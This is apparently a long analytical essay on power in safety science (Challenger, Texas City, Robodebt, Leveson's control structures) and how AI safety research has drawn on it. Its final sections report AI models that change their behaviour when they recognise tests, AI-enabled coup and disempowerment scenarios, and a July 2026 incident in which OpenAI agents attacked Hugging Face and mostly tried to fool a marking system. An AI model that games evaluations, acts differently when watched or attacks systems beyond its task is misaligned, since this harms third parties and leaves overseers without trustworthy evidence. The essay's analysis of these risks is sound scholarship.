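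Haavik wants safety research to be political again, as it was when Perrow warned that some risks were both inevitable and intolerable. He draws on the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's idea of a "risk object", something people identify as the source of a danger. Road deaths can come from unsafe drivers, cars or roads. Unsafe drivers may be drunk, tired or badly taught, and bad teaching may come from a shortage of money. Hilgartner thought the possible chains of causes were endless, so people have to choose where to stop.

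In the United States, explanations of car crashes often stopped at the drunk driver. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued that this let carmakers and the drinks industry disown the problem. It also drew attention away from planning rules that allowed bars in places people could reach only by car. The drunk driver is still at fault, and companies can benefit from a focus on the driver without having caused it. To show that power was responsible for that focus, a researcher would need evidence that carmakers or the drinks industry had promoted this view of the problem or suppressed others.

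Haavik's example comes from the Norwegian oil industry, which plans for a standard list of hazards and accidents. When digital technology moved some work from platforms to offices on land, he expected a debate about what belonged on the list. A study instead concluded that the list needed no changes, because the types of accident would stay much the same. That may well be correct, since fires can still break out on a platform when someone on land is watching the instruments. But the list would not prompt anyone to ask whether the new arrangement was wise, or who would gain from it.

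Haavik wants researchers to ask what kind of society people want and how they could live without some high-risk systems. His case does not depend on power causing accidents, because those questions would matter even if every recorded accident came from an honest mistake.

### Accountability and control

James Reason did much to extend the study of error from operators to managers, but he also thought that investigators could look too far back. According to Dekker and Nyce, he worried that remote causes dilute accountability. They mention two explanations that face this objection. The Soviet scientist Valery Legasov saw Chernobyl as the culmination of how the Soviet economy had been run for decades. The investigators of the Columbia accident linked it to policy and budgets after the Cold War.

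The objection to citing remote causes has some force. The same economy supported every Soviet reactor, so it cannot explain why the one at Chernobyl exploded, though it may explain why Soviet reactors were more dangerous than others. A plant manager also cannot reform an economy. But citing remote causes doesn't always dilute accountability. Particular people proposed and approved NASA's budgets, and an investigator who names them makes more people accountable.

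Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, offers a way to include people at the top without making power the main subject. She explains it with a thermostat, which has a target temperature, measures the room and turns the heating on or off. Safety similarly requires somebody at every level of an organisation, and above it, to have both a means of influencing the level below and feedback about what it is doing. For example, a regulator sets standards for a company and receives reports on accidents, and the company's managers set procedures for operators and receive reports from them.

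Leveson calls this arrangement a safety control structure. Her example for a typical regulated US industry has one branch for developing a product and another for operating it. The branches need to communicate, because a manufacturer must tell its customers how it assumed they would use and maintain the equipment, and needs to hear from them how the equipment performs.

Her analysis of Columbia shows how control can weaken over time. Successful shuttle launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more. Budget cuts reduced the shuttle programme's purchasing power by 40 per cent in the decade before the accident, and safety work lost priority. Because accidents take time to happen, the cuts seemed harmless, which encouraged further cuts. An investigator looking only for abuses of rank could easily miss this process, because nobody had to overrule an objection for it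 to happen.

Leveson associates the habit of blaming operators with industries that have many accidents. Blaming managers can also hinder learning, because managers who expect investigators to look for abuses of power have good reason to write less down. Investigators may get fuller answers if they ask which control was missing, which is less threatening than asking who misused their authority.

Silbey criticised earlier work by Leveson and several colleagues for being too confident that organisations can collect the information they need and that people will believe it. The arrows in a control diagram do not show whether a manager believes what a technician tells him.

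Leveson's approach can accommodate much of this criticism, because she counts incentives, insurance, courts and culture as means of control. Beside each arrow in the control diagram, an analyst could note who pays the person reporting, who can dismiss them and what happened to the last person who brought bad news. Power would then help explain why a control failed, and the control structure would show which of the organisation's inequalities had mattered. This is more precise than treating power as a separate cause, and more realistic than assuming that reports always get through.

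### When power explains too much

Dekker and Nyce conclude that power is everywhere in safety. If so, it is present both in organisations that have accidents and in those that do not, so its presence cannot explain the difference. Researchers can instead compare specific things, such as whether a junior can stop an operation, who controls her promotion and how many people a warning has to pass through. Silbey mentions a 1995 study by Klein and colleagues which found that norms differed less between ranks in high reliability organisations than in most others. This is the right sort of comparison, although it does not show that the similarity made those organisations safer.

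Critics also want better evidence and more practical results. Henriqson and colleagues acknowledge that others fault interpretive research on culture for not offering practical solutions. Leveson is more sharply critical of Safety-II, Erik Hollnagel's proposal to learn from what goes right as well as from what goes wrong. She says that he attributes beliefs to engineers with almost no examples or citations. Research on power, which she was not discussing, should meet the same standard, as Collinson's findings on reporting do. The claim that safety culture governs workers from within is much harder to test, because its supporters could cite both a worker who follows the rules and one who resists them as evidence.

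Mainstream research has a similar weakness, as Rijpma found in the debate between normal accident theory and high reliability research.

Another difficulty is that researchers usually choose their cases after an accident has happened, so Perrow's warning about hindsight applies to unequal ranks and tight budgets as much as to any other condition. Silbey uses this reasoning against BP when she points out that workers were also tired at sites with no major accident. But those sites presumably had the same hierarchy and some of the same underfunding, so the reasoning also applies to her preferred explanation.

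Power may influence which accidents people hear about. Two years before the Exxon Valdez disaster, another tanker, the Stuyvesant, leaked around a million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Alaska. The oil never reached the shore, and the spill went largely unnoticed. Dekker and Nyce suggest that what looks like luck in such cases is often the result of organisational power. But wind and currents would explain this case just as well, unless someone can show that an interested party kept the spill quiet.

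Dekker and Nyce admit that researchers struggle to get access to elites. Much of the research therefore relies on people lower down, whose accounts are good evidence of what happened to them but weaker evidence of why their superiors acted as they did. Inquiries such as the Robodebt Royal Commission can compel senior people to testify, but they usually begin only after something has gone badly wrong, so they cannot provide the missing comparison with organisations where nothing did.

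### Why operators get the blame

Perrow and Sagan thought that operators get blamed partly because this suits more powerful people. Dekker and Nyce explain the blame without this motive, arguing that investigators can demonstrate a cause more easily when it is close to the accident. If a director cut the maintenance budget years earlier, it is harder to show that the cut caused the accident, because many later decisions could have changed the outcome.

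The two explanations, closeness to the accident and low rank, usually predict the same report, because the person closest to an accident tends to be low in rank. They differ when somebody senior is closest. At Tenerife, the Spanish investigators attributed the fundamental cause to the KLM captain, the highest-ranking person on his aircraft. This fits closeness better than rank, although he worked for a foreign airline and had died, so he could not defend himself. A proper test would need many such cases, including some in which blaming the senior employee would have seriously harmed the company.

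Silbey describes Beamish's research on an oil leak that lasted 38 years in the Guadalupe Dunes, between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The responsible agencies were set up for sudden spills and had no category for a continuous one, so they treated the leak as routine until oil began to appear in the ocean. There was no single event from which to trace a cause. The case supports Dekker and Nyce's view that accepted methods affect what investigators find, but it does not rule out that somebody also benefited from the agencies' inattention.

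Dekker and Nyce still regard this as power, because accepted methods determine whose actions become known. A sceptic could call it a limitation of evidence that happens to favour managers. One test would be to adopt a method that traces decisions further up the organisation, such as Leveson's, and see who objects. Resistance from executives would suggest that their interests had helped keep the old method in use, while acceptance would make habit the better explanation.

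### A test for telling the explanations apart

The test below is this reference's own proposal. It compares three explanations of a dangerous decision: people lacked information, they shared a culture that made the risk seem acceptable, or somebody's power settled the matter. A piece of evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. For power and culture, the relevant ratio is

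P(evidence | power) / P(evidence | culture)

If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence is of little use. Silence in a meeting often has such a ratio, because people keep quiet both when they agree and when they are afraid. The evidence in the table should be more useful.

| | Lack of information | Shared culture | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent | Few people object until they learn the missing fact, and then people of any rank may | Few insiders of any rank object, although they have the facts; newcomers and outsiders are more likely to | Juniors object, or tell one another but not their superiors |
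| Reversals | New evidence changes the decision, whoever brings it | People reinterpret new evidence to fit the decision | A superior or a customer gets the decision changed without new evidence |
| Who bears the cost | No regular connection with rank | Decision-makers accept the same risk for themselves | People with little say bear most of it |

Dated drafts show whether a recommendation changed before or after new evidence arrived. Message logs and distribution lists show who knew what, while contracts and promotion records show who depended on whom. Private messages are especially valuable because they can reveal concerns that people did not raise with their managers. If someone tells a colleague that a plan is dangerous but says nothing to her manager, she knew about the danger and did not believe the plan was safe. She may have kept quiet out of fear or because she thought the decision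 was her manager's to make, so an interviewer should ask what she expected to happen if she objected. Interviewers should also speak to people of different ranks separately and ask each what would have changed their mind.

Silbey writes that information which could have prompted more caution is often missing, buried or discredited. If nobody had the information, power over the decision probably made little difference. If somebody buried it, that person used power over what others could know. Discredited information is harder to classify, because managers may have rejected a warning either because it conflicted with what everyone believed or because it came from somebody junior. An investigator could check whether managers took a similar warning from a senior person seriously. If they did, rank probably made the difference.

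Harm to others is the weakest evidence of the three, because people can sincerely misjudge risks to others. It is stronger evidence if the decision-makers refused to take the same risk themselves.

Different explanations may be true at different stages. A director who never heard about a fault lacked information, but perhaps only because a manager had deleted it from a report. The investigator should therefore repeat the test for each earlier decision. At Texas City, she could start by looking for requests for more staff. If a refinery manager had made one and headquarters had refused it, power would be a likely explanation for the overtime. If everyone from the operators upwards thought the overtime was normal, culture would be more likely. If headquarters had no figures on overtime, she would need to find out who had decided not to collect them.

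The test works least well on the kind of power Lukes described, which leaves no dissent to find and so would look just like a shared culture in the records. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need a comparison like the one suggested for the paper mill, between crews that do the same work under different incentives.

Before reading the files, investigators should write down what each explanation predicts. They should also study some decisions that ended safely. If another refinery had refused the same requests for staff and never had a serious accident, the refusal at Texas City could not fully explain the accident there.

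## What AI safety research has taken from safety science

Most AI safety researchers trained as computer scientists, and much of their work concerns the model, the trained program at the centre of an AI system. They measure what it can do, train it to refuse dangerous requests and build filters to catch what gets through. A smaller group argues that accidents seldom come from one component, so work on the model alone cannot make anyone safe. The two groups clashed in early 2025 over a large international survey of AI risks.

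### Dobbe's reply to the International AI Safety Report

In January 2025, 96 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full International AI Safety Report. It covered general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that people can use for many different tasks. A week later, Roel Dobbe, who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that the report framed the problem too narrowly. The report had concluded that even the best technical safeguards still had serious limitations, which Dobbe thought was to be expected.

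Dobbe began with the report's glossary, which describes a system as one or more AI models plus other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, and treats safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. He objected that this leaves out the people who use the system and the rules they work under. An engineer who defines the system as software alone will look for remedies in the software, and may never consider training the users or banning a particular use.

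He also argued that the paper confused safety with reliability, a mistake Leveson had long warned about. A face-recognition program may identify people correctly every time and still be unsafe, because officials can use it to persecute them. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

Dobbe's most radical claim is that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He draws on what Leveson called the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but programmers can always add more software to fix a fault, until nobody understands the whole system. Dobbe regards large AI models as the extreme case, because even their developers cannot explain how they work. He suggested that simpler models or other solutions would serve many safety-critical settings better.

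He was not entirely fair to the report. As he acknowledged, it discusses competitive pressure and how much more companies know about their systems than governments do. It even recommends system safety methods, though not in the executive summary. His argument is also weaker for some dangers than for others. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any setting, so training it to refuse is a sensible precaution.

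Dobbe mentions power mostly outside his technical argument. He opens with technology billionaires interfering in elections, and later complains that industry dominates the European bodies that write AI standards. Near the end he hopes that system safety will give "voice and power" to people who bear the harm. In the technical argument he only implies power. He says that competitive or financial pressure leads companies to patch software when they should redesign it, but not who makes that choice or who could refuse. He also asks how the risks listed in the report were chosen, which is a question about agenda power, but he then concentrates on the report's definitions.

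### Six unlearned lessons

Kroll and colleagues, writing in July 2026, focus more on what happens inside organisations. They list six lessons from past disasters that they think the AI industry has not learned: organisations underestimate risks, reward the wrong things, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users.

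Kroll and colleagues write that AI companies reward staff for releases and growth, while their safety reviewers cannot veto a launch. They list the missing veto as a symptom of bad incentives, but it shows that reviewers lack power, which requires a different remedy. A company could pay its reviewers generously for finding faults and still ignore what they find.

Kroll and colleagues' main example of concealed risk is Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed its bonds would lose a dangerous amount of value if interest rates rose, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run by depositors destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues blame short-term profit and a culture that rejected unwelcome information. They do not establish whether an executive demanded the new assumptions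 or the risk staff supplied them unprompted. A demand from an executive would be power in Dahl's sense. If the staff acted unprompted, they may have been anticipating what their superiors wanted, as in Robodebt, or honestly trying to correct the model.

The same lesson applies to a different situation at Meta, where a chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. If she is right, the researchers had delivered the bad news and needed someone with authority to act on it, so better reporting would not have helped.

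Power can also work without anyone ignoring or silencing a warning. A US healthcare program selected patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that cost was a poor measure of need. Kroll and colleagues reasonably class this as poor risk perception, but it is also a good example of power in routine and knowledge, because a convenient category determined who got extra care.

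They discuss power explicitly when they propose remedies. They cite Silbey's warning that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install, and describe culture as "power-laden". They argue that giving a junior permission to overrule a senior only works if the organisation has already decided to accept the loss. They apply the same reasoning to official critics. Experiments on teams have found that appointing a devil's advocate achieves little when colleagues know the dissent is a formality. They also argue that consulting the people a system affects means little unless those people gain some power over it.

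Kroll and colleagues' most practical example comes from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large websites running often work with an error budget, an agreed amount of failure. If a service promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used those minutes, new features may have to wait. The standard textbook on the method claims that this takes the politics out of the argument between the engineers and the product developers. Kroll and colleagues reply that it moves the politics to an earlier stage, when leaders agree to the limit. Leaders can often still override the limit, but this is deliberately made difficult and requires a written review.

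The error budget shows that a company can commit itself to a limit in advance. But a web company loses money and customers when it has an outage, so its leaders have a reason to accept the limit. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, someone outside the company has to impose the commitment, for example through regulation.

### Earlier borrowing from Leveson

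Three years before his reply to the report, Dobbe (2022) applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. He also set out what any controller, human or automatic, needs: a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results and an adequate model of what it controls.

He tested these conditions on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Some families lost their homes. In his analysis, the system acted on illegitimate inputs, had no model of what an accusation would do to a family, and lacked safeguards. The analysis gives designers useful requirements, such as a proper route of appeal, but it does not explain why officials had managed without one. In Robodebt, the government expected to save money by doing without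 the old checks.

One of Dobbe's seven lessons is that blame is the enemy of safety. Following Dekker's work on just culture, he wrote that an organisation must decide who judges a risky act and who chooses the judges. This is a question about power, though he put it under the heading of culture. He named power directly in his conclusion, warning that system safety methods will always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships". He wanted this made explicit and vulnerable people given a part in decisions, but he did not explain how to give them one in any of the seven lessons.

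In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about whether such methods would work in their industry. All 30 dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced two methods in about five minutes each, using a car tyre and a new surgical technique as examples.

Failure mode and effects analysis, the older method, goes through a product part by part and asks how each could fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity (S), its likelihood of occurring (O) and the difficulty of detecting it (D), and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

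RPN = S × O × D

Suppose a hospital is assessing a chatbot that might recommend the wrong dose of a drug. The team scores this failure 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and multiplies the scores to get 180. If the hospital investigates everything above 100, it will investigate this failure. But if a manager persuades the team that 2 is a fairer score for occurrence, the result falls to 90 and the hospital won't investigate, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

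The other method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from Leveson. A team using it first lists the losses it must prevent and draws the control structure. It then looks for unsafe actions, such as an instruction that comes too late, and works out how each could happen. The practitioners liked the order that both methods would bring to their work. They were less sure how to apply the methods to a general-purpose model, whose developers cannot know everything people will do with it.

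Their doubts often concerned power, even when they did not use the word. Some asked whether "effect" meant an effect on users, on society or on the company, and whose interests they were supposed to protect. An AI ethics analyst said that the team assessing a component might not "have decision-making power" to act on what it found, and added that this kind of work earned no revenue and could hold up a launch. In some companies, product teams could choose whether to have an ethical review.

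Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. They collected first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering, mostly at large companies, and the interviews date from 2022. The participants were also the people whose advice product teams might ignore, so a fuller study would interview more people from those teams. The study is still useful evidence that the obstacles lay less in the methods than in who had the power to make others act on the results.

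### Whether the dispute about power came too

AI researchers mostly took methods from safety science but not its dispute over power, partly because Leveson's approach, the one they borrowed most, does not make power its main subject. Neither of the two methods in the interviews requires an analyst to record who can overrule a finding.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) borrows even more narrowly. It turns principles from high reliability research, such as a preoccupation with failure, into rules for researchers on documentation, adversarial testing and layered checks. It contrasts these with "broad organizational advice". Such rules may well improve research, but a scientist could follow all of them and still lack the power to stop unsafe work, which even a junior sailor has on an aircraft carrier.

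Researchers have also applied Vaughan's side of the Challenger debate to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare today's AI companies with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. They find production pressure, false confidence from past success, structural secrecy and weakening oversight in all of them. They stress that none of this requires bad intentions, and they think it is too comfortable to explain it by saying that managers knowingly trade safety for profit.

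Barkett and colleagues' recommendations read more like Perrow's. They want safety staff who can delay or stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, written answers from companies to safety objections, and outside evaluators whose access does not depend on the company's cooperation. If everyone had come to regard a risk as normal, a veto would achieve little, because the people holding it would see no reason to use it. Barkett and colleagues could reply that safety staff who answer to someone outside the product teams are less likely to absorb those teams' habits. That seems right, but it means reporting lines affect what people come to see as normal.

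AI safety research that borrows from safety science has weaker evidence about AI companies than about the old disasters. Vaughan could use NASA's internal documents and testimony. Few outsiders have seen comparable records from an AI company, so it is hard to tell whether managers there overruled warnings or never recognised them as warnings.

Kroll and colleagues took more of the dispute from safety science. They use Silbey to ask who has the authority to define safety, and they discuss the disagreement between Perrow and the high reliability researchers over whether extra controls help. But they mostly follow Vaughan's account of Challenger, which Perrow thought hid the managers' use of their authority. AI researchers who do put power at the centre, such as Kalluri, and Kasy and Abebe, have generally not come to it through the study of accidents.

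### Power as an outcome to fear

Another part of AI safety research does give power a lot of attention, but mainly as something that people or machines might gain. Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research organisation Forethought argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. People who attempt coups have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help. AI systems could do much of their work without refusing, and somebody might secretly train the systems to be loyal to one person.

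Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems supply most of those needs, people could lose influence over these institutions without anyone seizing power or any single AI system resisting human control.

Safety science treats power mostly as a cause of accidents or of false accounts of them. Its findings are therefore not automatically evidence about whether people will use AI to seize power. The Challenger hearings, for example, show how managers' rank affected a launch decision, but they are almost no help in judging whether anyone will use AI to take over a government. A coup could also succeed through AI systems that had never had an accident.

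Power over an AI company's safety decisions could help somebody gain the kind of power that Forethought fears. Many people in this reference's cases objected, such as Boisjoly at Thiokol and Colleen Taylor at Robodebt. They failed to stop the decisions they opposed, but they made those decisions harder to take and left a record for investigators. A company that hands its safety checks to AI systems will have fewer employees who can object, refuse or go to a regulator. It might train those systems to raise concerns, and they would have no promotion at stake, but the company would still decide what they objected to and who heard about it.

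### How far the comparison holds

The best reason to doubt the analogy with aircraft and chemical plants is that AI systems, unlike mechanical parts such as O-rings, can change their behaviour because they are being tested. Some recent models do this when they recognise test conditions. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found that one of Anthropic's models mentioned being tested so often that the tests could not provide reliable evidence about its real tendencies.

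People respond to being watched, and safety scientists have long experience with this. Norwegian oil workers, for example, tidied up before the regulator came. AI safety researchers can therefore learn something from how inspectors deal with people who know about an inspection. But inspectors can usually guess what a worker wants, because they want similar things themselves. Nobody can yet do that confidently for an AI model, which is a good reason to study models directly.

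Another difficulty is the lack of accident history. Airlines and reactor operators have decades of records, but the most capable AI models are new and companies replace them within months, so it is hard to estimate how likely a serious failure is. This is less of a problem for Leveson's methods than for most others, because an analyst can use them to look for unsafe states without assigning probabilities.

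The lack of a mature standard for AI is a problem for Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance, because people can drift away from a standard only if they have one. NASA had formal criteria for the shuttle's O-rings. Barkett and colleagues recognise that a new technology has no mature standard, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. An outsider may then be unable to say what counts as deviance. Whoever writes the first standards will have considerable power, and at present that is mostly the AI companies.

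A defender of mainstream AI safety research could also say that the field has already moved towards studying organisations. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research. They recognised that a company that finds alarming behaviour in its model might act quickly or play it down to protect other priorities. They also concluded that audits of organisational safety were not yet common in AI. This answers much of Dobbe's complaint. But the participants left policy research outside their scope, and an audit's usefulness depends heavily on who can order it and see the results.

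AI companies' written commitments are uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the safety policies of 12 developers and found that eight scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, for measures such as interviewing engineers about early signs of risk and holding safety drills. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had arguably the strongest commitments on speaking up. These scores measure promises, so they cannot show what happens to an employee who reports a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as more structured than a year earlier, but also finds limited evidence of how well it works in practice.

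### Risk "from AI"

Kroll and colleagues want AI researchers to study organisations as well. They also reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from future inventions, especially when those questions distract from how harm arises in systems already in use. They think researchers worried about human extinction have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignored safety science.

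The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports much of this research on organisations. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June but let the test continue, and a better-run company could probably have stopped the same agents then.

But the organisation explains only part of what happened. OpenAI had not told its agents to attack another company, and most of the agents that METR classified were apparently trying to fool the marking system. Weak supervision explains why they got so far, but explaining why they acted this way at all requires research on how training produces such behaviour. Kroll and colleagues consider this model-level work insufficient on its own.

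They could reply that they never dismissed technical research and that the agents were part of a larger system. Both points are fair, and the incident is compatible with their claim that harm depends on the whole system. It is much less compatible with treating dangerous behaviour by AI systems as a distraction. Rejecting questions about future inventions also fits poorly with the method they recommend. Leveson's analysis starts with a list of losses that must never happen, including ones that have not happened yet, and a team could include "agents escape our control".

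The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI ruled out both the question about safeguards that Dobbe and Kroll would have wanted answered and the question about training that a specialist in AI models would have asked first.
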